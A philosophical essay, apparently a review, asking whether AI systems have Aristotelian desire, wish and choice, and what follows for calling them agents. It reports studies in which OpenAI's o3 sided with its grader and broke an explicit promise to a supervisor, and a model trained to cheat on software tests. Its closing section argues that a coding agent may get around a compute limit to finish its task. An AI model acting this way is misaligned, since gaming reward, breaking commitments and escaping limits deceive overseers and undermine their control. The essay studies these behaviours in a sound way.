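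The evidence about the learning signal itself comes from neuroscience. Cells in two regions deep in the brain release dopamine, and they become briefly more active when a hungry animal gets something tasty. In 2001, Bao, Chan and Merzenich played a tone to rats and then stimulated one of these regions. The rats' hearing areas reorganized to respond better to that tone, but not when the researchers blocked the dopamine receptors there.

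Tan thinks that "actor-critic" programs have something that plays the same role. The actor selects actions, and the critic estimates how much reward lies ahead. After each action, the critic compares its old estimate with the reward plus its new estimate, and the program uses the difference to adjust both parts. In the vacuum cleaner's trip to the kitchen, that difference was 3.5. Tan uses the theory that an internal state represents whatever it has the function of indicating to argue that these programs can represent things as rewards. If so, they can have desires without consciousness or a body.

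This is the most direct argument that ordinary machine learning creates desires, and it depends heavily on where functions come from. If the robot's dirt sensor also responds to dark carpet, the robot will get rewards for dark carpet too. We can say that the robot still wants dirt only if the sensor is for detecting dirt. But unlike a dog's tongue, which has no designer, the sensor has its function only because engineers designed it that way.

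Schroeder's theory also has the strange implication that a language model would lose its desires on the day training ended, even if it behaved exactly as it had the day before. Developers normally stop adjusting a model before they release it, so nothing the released model represents can produce the learning signal that Schroeder's definition requires. Butlin's account implies that the model is still an agent. A person who could no longer learn from reward would presumably still get thirsty, which suggests that learning signals help to create desires but are not themselves desires.

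Tan needs to exclude AlexNet as well, because it also learned from an error signal. One could answer that AlexNet was given the correct label during training, whereas a reward only strengthens what the system was already doing. That seems right, but Schroeder's theory then needs a distinction much like Butlin's.

An actor-critic program could satisfy Schroeder's definition completely and still lack the pleasure that appetite requires on Aristotle's account.

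### Desire as the best explanation of behavior

Under Dennett's approach, called interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behavior better than any rival account. The system doesn't have to meet any further condition, such as having learned in a particular way.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have used this approach to ask what ChatGPT wants. If a user types a complaint about a leaking tap, ChatGPT offers advice on washers. Although ChatGPT was first trained to predict text, a desire to help the user explains this response better than a desire to predict text, because a likely continuation on the web would be somebody else with the same complaint. A desire to help also predicts, at least roughly, what ChatGPT will do with questions about tax forms and French verbs.

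Interpretationism avoids two of the difficulties above. On this view, a model keeps its desires when training stops, because it behaves as before, and a perfect copy has the same desires as the original, whatever the copy's history.

Its critics reply that it gives no way to distinguish a desire from a function. OpenAI built ChatGPT to help users, and anyone who knows this can predict the advice about washers without supposing that ChatGPT wants anything. Similarly, one can predict that a heart will beat faster when its owner climbs stairs by imagining that it wants to supply the muscles with blood, but nobody concludes from this that hearts have desires.

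An interpretationist can answer that physiology explains the heart without mentioning wanting, and that desires are worth attributing only when behavior is too varied for any simpler account to predict. The interpretationist can add that ChatGPT helps people in ways that nobody listed in advance, so even someone who speaks only of its function has to work out what it "knows" and which means it will choose. This answer is fair about the heart but weaker about ChatGPT, because it shows only that a very flexible function looks like a desire from the outside. A waiter who is charming to every table may like people or may be working for tips, and both explanations may predict the same behavior all evening.

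To choose between explanations of the waiter's behavior, we would look for a situation in which they predict different things, such as a table that has already paid and left a poor tip. An interpretationist can test machines the same way, and the experiments on reward-seeking follow this approach. But even complete success would not satisfy Aristotle. When a leashed dog smells a sausage, something is going on in the dog that the leash frustrates. Interpretationists can correctly say that the dog would run if someone let it go, but this leaves out how the sausage smells to it.

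### Whether language models side with their grader

During training, an automatic process called a grader scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

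They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which certain false claims were true. In one version of this world, OpenAI's grader gave higher scores to one programming style while users preferred the opposite style. In the other version, the preferences were reversed. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each version and then gave both copies the same programming tasks. They chose styles with no correct answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. They could then calculate:

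gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of the same style when the grader opposes it

If a copy used double quotation marks 70 percent of the time when it believed the grader liked them and 30 percent when it believed the users liked them, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favor. For most of the programming results, the team used log-odds, a related scale that allows fairer comparisons between rare and common styles.

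The team trained the beliefs into the models because a capable model that read them in its instructions might disbelieve them or suspect a test. The documents described what people and graders preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the models could not imitate an example. The grader and the users had to have different preferences, because models that learned only one party's taste tended to assume that the others shared it.

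To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

The researchers then studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their behavior changed little when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

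A further test involved honesty. The model had made an explicit promise to a supervisor and could complete its task only by breaking it. Some documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others said the reverse. Each version of the model broke its promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | When it believed the grader rewarded completion | When it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
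|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In many cases the choice was explicit in the later version's written reasoning. The team also tested gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and a version of it that others had trained to cheat on software tests. The average shift toward the grader was 33 points in the ordinary model and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

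These results are more informative than the coin game. The later o3 acted differently depending on what it believed the grader would approve of, even in tests that gave it no reward, and in these experiments its belief was false. It therefore has much of the structure of Aristotle's account, in which an animal pursues or avoids an object according to how the object appears to it. The interpretationist also has a better case here than with ordinary helpfulness, because a desire for the grader's approval predicts the broken promises, while a function of serving OpenAI's wishes does not.

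But the experiment does not show whether approval appears good to the model. The model was wrong about what would earn approval, as the chess program was wrong about what would win, and neither error concerned whether the result was worth having. Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking to include both models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it for something else, such as avoiding changes to themselves. Aristotle would need to know which kind of model this was, since someone who desires a means does so for the sake of an end. The experiment also gives no evidence about whether the model feels pleasure or whether approval does it any good.

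It is also uncertain how widely the result applies. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The blogger vigji tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, December 2026). Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the effect may depend on something particular to OpenAI's models. The failed replication counts against the idea that any training by reward produces a reward-seeker, but one result on a different model does not overturn the findings about o3.

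### Why training might spread such a trait

*Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation of why only some training runs produce reward-seekers. A model trained on a single game can do well by learning that game's tricks. If it trains on thousands of different tasks, each trick helps with only a few, but a habit of predicting what the grader will check may help with nearly all of them. In the essay's mathematical model, this habit can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided training is varied enough.

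The result depends mainly on the assumptions that thinking about reward gives the trained system an advantage on average, and that this thinking carries over between tasks at least as well as more specific skills do. The essay acknowledges that other parts of its model are unrealistic, such as the assumption that ordinary improvement at a task does not make the system any better at that task when it reasons about reward. One reader objected that the model leaves out the training needed to acquire a skill, and added that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking.

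A more formal version appeared on December 3, 2026, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They tested it on several training setups and models. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward.

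If the prediction holds up, developers who widen their training may produce more reward-seeking in their systems, whether they want it or not. But explaining how a trait spreads does not show whether the trait is a desire. Natural selection gave roses thorns that keep animals from eating them, and it gave dogs a liking for meat, but only the liking is a desire. The framework could be correct about both kinds of trait without distinguishing them, so it does not address Aristotle's notion of the apparent good.

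### What models say they prefer

Researchers can also ask a model what it prefers. Its answers are better evidence if they stay the same when someone rewords the question, and better still if they agree with what the model does when it has a choice. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk should also prefer tea to milk, so that their choices fit a single ranking. The larger models' choices fitted such a ranking better than the smaller models' did.

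Consistency would show that the answers aren't random, but a ranking can be consistent without expressing a desire. The travel website that books the "best" flight also ranks its options consistently. A model might rank outcomes consistently because it has learned from its training text how people tend to rank them.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a small project that shows how much a model's stated attitudes can depend on accidents of training. Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself and about moral dilemmas. It rated each answer from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and the rating became the reward. In half the runs, the model was told that it could use the rating to shape itself, and in the other half it was only asked for a grade.

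All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models differed greatly. One produced declarations of love for the universe, another declarations of loyalty to the Party, and others strings of hyphenated nonsense or claims that their own answers deserved full marks. Each model's answers were largely consistent with one another. So a model can have fairly stable stated attitudes even though a slightly different run would have given it others. This does not by itself make the attitudes less real, since a person's tastes also depend on luck.

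The models' reports about feelings are harder to take seriously. Before training, the model always denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering. Afterward, many versions reported feelings, but Zhong found that many also tended to answer "yes" to any question. The project did not test whether the stated attitudes guided choices outside conversation, and Zhong calls it mostly a toy project. The project does show that letting a system set its own reward is not enough to give it a view of what is worth wanting, since it can learn to give itself full marks.

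An experiment from 2024 came closer to testing for pleasure and pain. Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues asked language models to play a simple game for points, and told them that the highest-scoring option also carried a penalty of pain. Several models gave up points once the pain was described as severe enough. Their stated aversion guided their choices by degrees, as an animal's aversion would. But the pain existed only as a word in the instructions. A person playing the same game for an imaginary character would make the same trade without being hurt by either option.

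## Whether a machine could have rational desire

A machine that feels neither pleasure nor pain has no appetite in Aristotle's sense. It might still have wish, since a person can wish for an end, such as health, without enjoying anything at the time. Language models reason about ends and means far better than a dog can, so wish may seem to be the kind of desire a machine is most likely to have.

### From a wish to an act

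A wish does not tell anyone what to do. To act on a wish, a person has to deliberate, which means working back from the end to something she can do herself. Aristotle describes this in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and in the *Metaphysics* he gives the example of a doctor, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The doctor wishes to make a patient healthy. She does not deliberate about whether to heal, because that is where she starts.
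2. She asks what health would require in this patient, and decides that the body must return to an even condition.
3. She asks what would bring that about, and the answer is warmth.
4. She asks what would warm the patient, and the answer is rubbing.
5. She can rub the patient now, so she stops deliberating, chooses to do it, and begins.

Aristotle added that if several means would work, people look for the easiest and best. They give up if a step proves impossible, for example because it requires money they cannot get.

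Choice is the desire the doctor has at the last step. She wants to rub the patient because she wants the patient to be well. This desire differs from her wish because its object is the rubbing, which is in her power, and from appetite because she may find rubbing tiresome. A medical student who went through the same steps on an exam would reach the same answer but choose nothing, because there is no patient whose health the student wishes for.

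A language-model agent can produce all the reasoning in this example. Unlike the student, it can also start the last step, but the software connected to it would carry out its command whether or not anything had wished for the result.

Bermúdez describes two roles that scholars have given deliberation beyond finding means. The doctor may have to work out what would count as health for a patient of ninety, and she may have to weigh this patient's needs against her other commitments. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-centered AI*, emphasize the first role. They compare deliberation to geometry, where someone constructing a square inside a circle cannot use just any method that produces the shape. Similarly, they argue, a speaker who wins people over by lying has not achieved a speaker's proper aim, and nobody can deliberate well in pursuit of a bad end.

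Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom (*phronesis*) from what translators call "cleverness". Cleverness is the ability to find means to any end, good or bad, so a burglar can have it. Practical wisdom belongs only to people who reason well about how to live and whose ends are good.

### Grönroos on wish

If deliberation starts from a wish, the wish has to come from somewhere other than deliberation. The philosopher Gösta Grönroos, whose account Bermúdez discusses at length, thinks wish is a basic desire of the reasoning part of the soul. People do not arrive at it by reasoning or develop it from their appetites. By nature it aims at the human good, which Aristotle called happiness and understood as living well.

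To explain why so many people wish for things that are bad for them, Grönroos separates the motivation in a wish from the picture of the good that guides it. A miser is motivated to live well, as everyone is, but wrongly pictures living well as having a lot of money. Aristotle compared wish to medicine, which by nature aims at health although someone can misuse it to cause disease. Grönroos also cites Aristotle's remark that bad people are full of regret, which makes sense if some part of them still wants what is really good.

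Bermúdez accepts that wish may be a basic motivation but thinks the picture goes wrong because of bad habits, rather than faulty reasoning as Grönroos holds, since Aristotle wrote that each type of character has its own view of what is fine and pleasant. Bermúdez also cites the *Politics*, where Aristotle says that children have wish from birth but learn to reason only later. This is hard to reconcile with calling wish a rational desire. Perhaps Aristotle meant that a baby already has the part of the soul that will later reason.

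Grönroos's distinction matters for machines because a language model could have a picture of a good life without any motivation to live it. It can describe a good human life in detail, and developers could train it to describe a good life for itself. On his account, neither description would express a wish unless the model was already drawn toward living well.

### Who sets human ends

Scholars disagree about whether reason or character gives people their ends. Aristotle seems to favor character. He repeatedly wrote that we deliberate about what leads to our ends and not about the ends themselves. In the *Eudemian Ethics* he compared an end to a starting point in geometry, which a proof has to assume, and concluded that virtue makes the end right.

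Terence Irwin, John McDowell and David Wiggins nevertheless give reason a large part in setting ends. They argue that an end such as "living well" is too vague to act on, so reason has to determine what it consists of. Irwin even says that Aristotle was wrong to deny that people reason about the first principles of ethics. Bermúdez replies that many of Aristotle's examples of ends, such as healing and wealth, are not vague. Reason still has to work out the details, but the end is already set when that reasoning starts.

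Jessica Moss argues that people come to see things as good through perception and imagination, which their upbringing has trained, and that reason only works out what to do about it. She traces everything they think about the good to things they have experienced with pleasure. Her reading fits what Aristotle wrote about deliberation, but Bermúdez objects that it makes reason follow character, whereas Aristotle wanted character to obey reason as a child obeys a father. It would also be odd for Aristotle to write books on ethics to help people become good if reasoning could not affect their ends.

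Bermúdez proposes that reason sets ends indirectly, by shaping character. For example, a stingy man cannot argue himself into liking generosity, but he can decide to give something away every week until he begins to enjoy it. To do this, he must already want to become a better person and be able to stick to a plan. Bermúdez thinks that people get both this desire and this ability from a good upbringing.

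This view makes good sense of both groups of passages. But it implies that reason can only improve on ends a person already has, since the wish to be better came from upbringing.

### What better reasoning could give a machine

If Moss is right, a machine that got better at finding means would become cleverer in Aristotle's sense, but it would never acquire an end that way. AI's great recent progress in mathematics and programming would then bring it no closer to having a wish.

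Irwin and McDowell give reasoning a larger role, but it must still start from an existing desire. A model might reason from "help people" to a detailed view of what helping involves, but the result would be a wish only if the model already desired to help people. A machine with no desires could reach a wish by reasoning only on a more extreme view, on which reason forms an idea of the good without relying on any existing desire, and this idea then produces a desire. Bermúdez finds little support for that view in Aristotle, who never describes philosophy converting a bad person.

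On Bermúdez's own view, a machine might be able to change its ends by choosing what to practice. Zhong's small model, which trained on its own ratings, had a limited form of that choice. But the stingy man's plan works because he already wants to be generous when he starts, and Zhong's setup gave the model no such wish.

### Whether practical wisdom can come from training

Several philosophers argue that no machine could have practical wisdom. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue*, say that practical wisdom means seeing what to do in a particular situation, which no rule can state in advance. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a trained system could behave as well as a nice teenager, who means well and has good habits. But a wise adult also knows when to break a rule and which of two values matters more in a given case.

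In one of their examples, a person has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day and then gets the chance to see a favorite band in a distant city. They think an adult might reasonably break the promise, whereas a teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, and they expect a machine to be like the teenager. Engineers could train a system on examples of keeping promises and on examples of pursuing what matters in one's own life. When the two conflict, the system would seem to need further training on how to rank them, and then perhaps more training on how to rank the rankings.

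Groff and Symons intend this argument to cover systems that learn as well as those that follow written rules. They hold that a learned system can only generalize from its examples, and that wisdom is not a matter of generalizing either. The argument is much less convincing against learning systems than against written rules. Aristotle thought that people gain practical wisdom from long experience of particular cases, which is why he said that the young can be good at geometry but not wise. Nobody gives people a final rule for ranking values, so the lack of one does not show that a network could not learn to rank them. A current language model can also discuss the geraniums sensibly, and may suggest asking a neighbor to water them.

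Groff and Symons could reply that experience makes people wise only because it develops a rational power that people already have. They think that wise judgment, unlike a program's behavior, does not consist of regular sequences, even probable ones. But a wise person who faced exactly the same situation twice would presumably judge it the same way both times, so some regularity seems compatible with wisdom.

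Even if Groff and Symons's argument succeeds, it does not rule out wish. Nice teenagers are not yet wise, but they wish for many things. Groff and Symons do assume that a well-behaved machine would have no feelings, but they do not argue for this assumption.

### An argument from what a machine is

Tabaczek's argument in *Virtuous AI* (2024) is based on what kind of thing an AI system is, so it applies whether or not the system learns. He accepts that a machine could have virtue in a thin sense, as a stable disposition that improves with practice. For example, a text editor might learn to recognize words that are not in its dictionary. He also allows for a "machine-based" prudence, as in a medical system that uses a patient's data to recommend good treatment.

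But Tabaczek denies that a machine could have virtue in the full sense, which involves intellect and will. An AI system is an artifact that engineers assemble from parts, and its goals depend on what they set it up to do. Training may give it dispositions that nobody specified, but he thinks these still depend on the engineers' goals. Following Aquinas, he also holds that human intellect and will belong to an immaterial soul, which no arrangement of matter can produce.

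Tabaczek's point about engineers shows little about desire, since a sheepdog's urge to herd also depends on what breeders and trainers wanted. His claim about the soul is much stronger, because if only a being with an immaterial soul or mind can wish, then no computer has a wish, however its makers train it. Aristotle gives this claim some support, since he thought that intellect has no bodily organ. But someone who does not believe in immaterial souls has no reason to accept Tabaczek's conclusion.

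### An argument from voluntary action

For Aristotle, an action is voluntary if its source is in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances. In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, Sison and Redín (2021) argue that machines meet neither condition. They argue that a machine's power and goal come from outside it, and that it cannot depart from its algorithm. It can choose the best means to an end but not the end itself. They conclude that a machine's behavior is closer to a forced movement made in ignorance than to a voluntary action.

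The claim about algorithms is misleading for learned systems. The instructions that programmers write for a neural network specify how to multiply and add numbers, and contain nothing about promises or suppliers. When OpenAI's o3 broke its promise to a supervisor, the computer followed those instructions perfectly, but nobody had written a rule telling the model to break promises. A learned system can therefore follow its algorithm exactly and still do things its makers neither chose nor foresaw.

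On Aristotle's account, human beings, too, deliberate about means and not ends. Aquinas agreed, writing in *Of The Will*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*, that choice concerns the means and that we do not control our desire for the ultimate end. If humans differ from machines here, it must be because humans already desire their end. Sison and Redín say that machines have no will, desires or preferences, but this is a premise of their argument, so they cannot use the argument to show that machines lack wish.

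Their comparison with forced movement is also weak. For Aristotle, a movement is forced when the agent contributes nothing to it, as when a wind carries someone off. An AI agent that spends a day writing a program contributes a great deal.

The requirement of knowledge is harder for a learned system to meet. Sison and Redín think that machines only process ones and zeros and never grasp whether anything is true or good. One can doubt this, since a list of which nerve cells fire in a doctor's brain would not show her grasp of medicine either. But a model that writes correct sentences about health may still not understand what health is.

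### Machines that judge which ends are good

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) proposed building machines that reason about ends as well as means. They were responding to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks it dangerous to give a machine a fixed objective. The machine may do exactly what we asked with terrible results, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Russell would instead have machines try to find out what people want, while remaining uncertain about it.

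Wright and Sparks think Russell should have gone further, because people sometimes want things that are pointless or bad. They want machines that can judge for themselves which ends are good. In their view, a machine that finds brilliant means to a pointless end is not really intelligent. They do not claim that machines could have autonomy in Immanuel Kant's sense, which requires a kind of freedom that machines may never have.

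Their other paper gives an example of what such a machine might do. Ebenezer works all the time, neglects his friends, and consistently prefers money to everything else. A machine that followed only his preferences would help him get more money. An Aristotelian machine would take his real end to be the right amount of money for a good life, and might be less willing to help him work through another weekend.

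If engineers built this machine, it would question the ends it serves, which Popa reserves for people. But judging that an end is good is different from wishing for it. A financial adviser can see that Ebenezer would be better off working less and still not care what happens to him. So the proposal does not yet describe a machine with wish.

Sparks and Wright also hold that people need a good character to judge well. A callous person may not notice that a colleague is grieving, and so may not see that anything needs to be done. If the same were true of machines, they could not judge ends well without something like feelings. But a language model may detect signs of grief in an email that a callous reader would miss, so detecting grief, at least, may not require sympathy.

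### Aquinas on intellect and will

Aquinas thought that every being with an intellect has a will, just as every being with senses has animal appetite. His "will" is close to Aristotle's wish. In the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether there is will in God*, he argued that everything seeks what completes its nature when it lacks it, and rests when it has it. Unlike a plant or an animal, a being with an intellect grasps what is good in general, so it necessarily tends toward the good as it understands it, and this tendency is will.

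*Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of Aquinas's *Summa contra Gentiles*, argues more briefly that a mind that understands something as good must will it, because the good that a mind understands is the proper object of will. Aquinas thought that intellect and will were the same thing only in God, and that in humans and angels they were separate powers that always occur together.

If Aquinas is right, a thinking machine without a will is impossible. But his claim does not establish whether any machine has a will. Someone who accepts it could conclude that a language model wills the good because it understands what is good, or that it does not understand because it wills nothing. A philosopher writing in Public Discourse (2024) reasons in the second way, arguing that a language model has no mind because there is no mind without a will and the model has no purposes of its own.

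Aquinas's claim is open to doubt. A man with severe depression may know that seeing his friends would do him good and feel no inclination to do so. Aquinas could say that the man still wishes to be well, since his condition distresses him. Some patients with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, are harder to explain this way. They can say what would be good for them but do nothing about it, and seem untroubled. Aquinas might answer that the injury keeps the will from having any effect. That is possible, but if a will can exist without any detectable effect, it is hard to see what evidence could count against his claim.

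### Wish without appetite

Every human being who wishes for something also has appetites, so the human case cannot show whether one could exist without the other. The essay in Public Discourse suggests that thinking about angels can correct the prejudice that only creatures like us have minds, and thinking about Aristotle's god can do the same.

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle describes a god that has no body and spends eternity thinking. It has no senses, so it has no hunger or thirst, but it does have pleasure, because its thinking is the most pleasant activity there is. Aristotle does not say that it wishes for anything. It lacks nothing, and it moves the heavens by being the object of their desire. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says it would be silly to praise the gods for self-control, because they have no bad appetites to control. So his god is an example of thought without appetite,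 but not of wish without appetite.

Aquinas's angels are a better example. According to *The will of the angels* (New Advent), they have intellect and will but no bodies or senses, so they have neither appetite nor spirit in Aristotle's sense. Aquinas treats talk of the fury of demons, who are fallen angels, as metaphor. Angels also choose without deliberating. An angel in the doctor's place would see at once what to do, without working back from health to warmth to rubbing. If choice without deliberation is possible, then choice doesn't require the long chains of reasoning that language models write out.

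However, Aquinas says that angels love and are glad, although they do not feel love or gladness as passions. Being glad in this sense means that the will rests in a good one already has. He gives the same answer to the objection that God cannot have a will because God lacks nothing. Willing, he says, includes delight in a good already possessed. A machine with an angel's kind of wish would not need to feel hunger, but it would need some way of being content when it got what it wished for.

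Aquinas's angels show that wish without appetite makes sense if one accepts his view of minds, but not that a computer could have it, because he thought that angels have intellect precisely because they are not made of matter. On Moss's reading of Aristotle, wish without appetite is impossible for any being that has to learn what is good, since people get their idea of the good from what they have enjoyed. A language model might get that idea from text written by people who have enjoyed many things, but it would then be like a man who has never tasted wine and has memorized what the critics say. He could pick an excellent bottle for his guests and explain why it is good, but he would have no reason of his own to want a glass.

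Grönroos's reading is more favorable because it does not derive wish from appetite, so a lack of appetite would not prevent a machine from having wish. But the machine would have to be drawn toward living well as the kind of thing it is, and nobody has yet explained what living well would be for a language model, apart from being useful to people.

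## What follows for calling AI systems agents

When engineers call a language model an agent, they usually mean something that does not depend on what living well would be for it, which nobody has explained. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton treat agency as a group of capacities that a system can have to different degrees. They list seven: representing the world, having goals, predicting the value of possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control.

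A system can have a low score and still count as an agent. A sponge larva has only the beginnings of a nervous system, but it swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room and turn itself on when the floor gets dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as people remember how limited it is. They contrast both with a speck of dust in a draft, which may follow a similar path without using any information to guide its movement.

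### Scoring a vacuum cleaner, a coding agent and a dog

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes a similar profile with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). On his account, one system is more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

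Dung's profile also requires goals, which the other abilities cannot replace. A robot that chose its movements at random might start itself and knock things over without help, but Dung would not count it as an agent, because it has no goals. So Dung and Aristotle agree that an agent must in some sense want something, but they disagree about what wanting requires. Dung adopts Dennett's test of whether attributing goals is useful, which bacteria and chess programs both pass. For Aristotle, something has to appear good or pleasant to the system.

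Rough scores for three familiar cases, using the seven capacities and then Aristotle's two tests, might look like this:

| | Robot vacuum cleaner | Coding agent | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representing the world | A map and a dust level | Detailed for code and text | Detailed for places, smells and people |
| Having goals | One narrow goal | Almost any programming task | Many goals |
| Predicting the value of actions | Little or none | Considerable | Considerable |
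| Deciding | When to start and stop | Considerable | Considerable |
| Planning | A route at most | Long tasks with many steps | A short way ahead |
| Learning from results | The layout of the rooms | Within a task, usually little afterward | Throughout life |
| Working without outside control | Considerable, in one house | Considerable, once it has a task | Considerable |
| Broad test: desire | No sign | No clear sign | Yes |
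| Narrow test: wish and choice | No | Can deliberate, but no clear sign of a wish | No |

On the seven capacities, the coding agent is much closer to the dog than to the vacuum cleaner, and it plans better than the dog does. The dog is an agent on Aristotle's broad test. The two machines apparently are not, and the coding agent's better planning does not bring it any closer to being one. All three fail the narrow test. Although the dog has desires, it cannot deliberate. The coding agent can, but it may have no wish to deliberate about.

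The Aristotelian tests put the coding agent in the same class as the vacuum cleaner, although the coding agent could delete a company's records and the vacuum cleaner could not. Anyone deciding how closely to supervise the two machines needs a longer profile of what each can do. An Aristotelian can accept that profile and still deny that the machines move themselves as an animal does.

Dung argues that an account of agency should not exclude machines, because one that does cannot explain how they differ from one another. This is a good reason to keep the profile but a weaker reason to call the machines it describes agents. We can compare how much cranes lift and how far they reach without deciding whether they are agents.

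The upper end of Dung's scale for goal-directedness comes closer to Aristotle. A system at that level represents how valuable an outcome is separately from which action leads to it, and uses both to decide what to do. Psychologists test animals for this ability by making a reward unappealing. Adams and Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of them ill after they ate the pellets. Those rats later pressed the lever less, even though no pellets came out during the test, whereas rats pressing only out of habit would have continued.

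A coding agent can pass a similar test. If a user remarks halfway through a task that speed no longer matters, the agent can stop working on speed without further training. But the pellets had become disgusting to the rats, while the coding agent had only read the user's remark. The test shows that the value a system assigns to an outcome guides its behavior, but not that the outcome ever appeared good to the system.

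### Prediction, explanation and blame

Calling a system without desire an agent does little harm to our predictions about it. Someone who expects a coding agent to try a second method when the first fails will usually be right. In the experiments on reward-seeking, what a model believed about its grader helped to predict whether it would break a promise. The predictions go wrong when people assume that the system resembles an animal in other ways. A hungry dog will look for food when nobody is watching, but a coding agent that has finished its work does not normally look for more, and it will not get bored if there is none.

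The philosopher Christian List thinks we often need the idea of agency to explain what a system does. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to stop at a junction. People want to know why it drove on rather than stopping. They would not learn this from a record of every calculation, but they might from an explanation in terms of the car's goals and its picture of the road. List excludes thermostats and chess computers because we can explain their behavior just as well by a rule that fixes what each will do next.

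Dung, however, credits a chess program with goals such as capturing the queen. Both philosophers draw on Dennett, so their disagreement suggests that the usefulness of such explanations depends partly on who needs them. A programmer may need only the rule, while an opponent has to think about the program's goals. List could answer that usefulness is only evidence of agency, as a driving license is evidence that someone can drive. That would leave open what agency consists in, and Aristotle's answer would still be a candidate.

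Explanations of what a machine does also end in a different place from explanations of what an animal does. A coding agent rewrites a function because a test failed, and it works on the test because a user asked for a payroll program. The user wants the program so that the staff get paid on time, so the explanation ends with a person. If a dog digs under a fence because it smells a rabbit, the explanation can end with the dog. An insurance agent also serves other people's ends, but she has her own reasons for doing so. If the word "agent" encourages people to end the explanation at the machine, they will miss what its work is for.

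Calling AI systems "agents" can do the most harm when people decide whom to blame or trust. At the May 2026 symposium that Facal summarizes, the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre warned that the label may confuse people about responsibility and moral standing. Hattiangadi thought people were more likely to treat the systems as agents than the systems were to become agents, and that people would therefore trust them too much.

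Alexis Morin-Martel described a danger in the opposite direction. We normally treat the people we deal with as answerable, expecting them to explain themselves and to apologize when they are wrong. Someone who can no longer tell people from machines may stop treating anyone this way. For example, a customer who assumes that a complaints department is a chatbot may be abusive to a human being. Changing the vocabulary would do little about this, because the confusion comes from how well the machines write.

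### Whether a machine without desire is safe

Something can be a threat without wanting anything. The smallpox virus had no desires, but it killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. The writer Andy Mullins cites an argument by Wang that machines are harmless because they have no self-awareness and so no inner drive to dominate, but the lack of such a drive isn't enough to show that they are harmless.

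Mullins (2025), in *Skynet Meets Planet of the Snakes*, argues that a machine could threaten humanity without being rational. The title refers to the AI that makes war on humans in the *Terminator* films. Mullins imagines a planet where snakes have evolved some of the social abilities of other animals. They post lookouts and hunt in groups, with some driving people into dead-end canyons where others wait, and they eventually kill every human. None of this requires reason, which Mullins, following Aquinas, thinks no machine could have. He concludes that AI could become dangerous well before it reached anything like human rationality, and that the best protection is to train its developers in justice.

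The thought experiment works against the view that only a rational machine could be dangerous. It gives less support to the claim that a machine without desire could be dangerous, because Mullins's snakes lack wish but have appetite, which Aristotle counts as a kind of desire. Mullins thinks engineers could reproduce animal appetite, with sensors in place of the senses and learning algorithms in place of habits formed in the brain.

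Fourie offers an argument based on Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity rather than on desire. Something is hypothetically necessary if it must be so for a certain end to be achieved. Aristotle's example in the *Physics* is that if a saw is to cut wood, it must be hard, and so it must be made of something like iron. Fourie's examples are a house, which needs bricks and beams in a certain arrangement, and a bed, which has to be stable and roughly level if someone is to sleep on it.

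Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. People impose an end on a system through its training, its instructions and the way they use it.
2. The end takes a long time to reach, in surroundings where computing power, money or access is limited.
3. The system can then reach the end only if it has enough of these resources and keeps running.
4. Training strengthens whatever leads to success, so the system may learn to acquire resources and avoid interruption, even if nobody listed these among its goals.

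AI researchers call such intermediate aims "instrumental goals". Suppose a company trains a coding agent on tasks that last for days, then runs it on a shared computer with a strict limit on processing time. The training rewards finishing and the limit makes finishing difficult, so the agent may look for a way around the limit. It doesn't have to find processing time attractive to do this. It needs the time to finish the task, just as a saw must be hard in order to cut.

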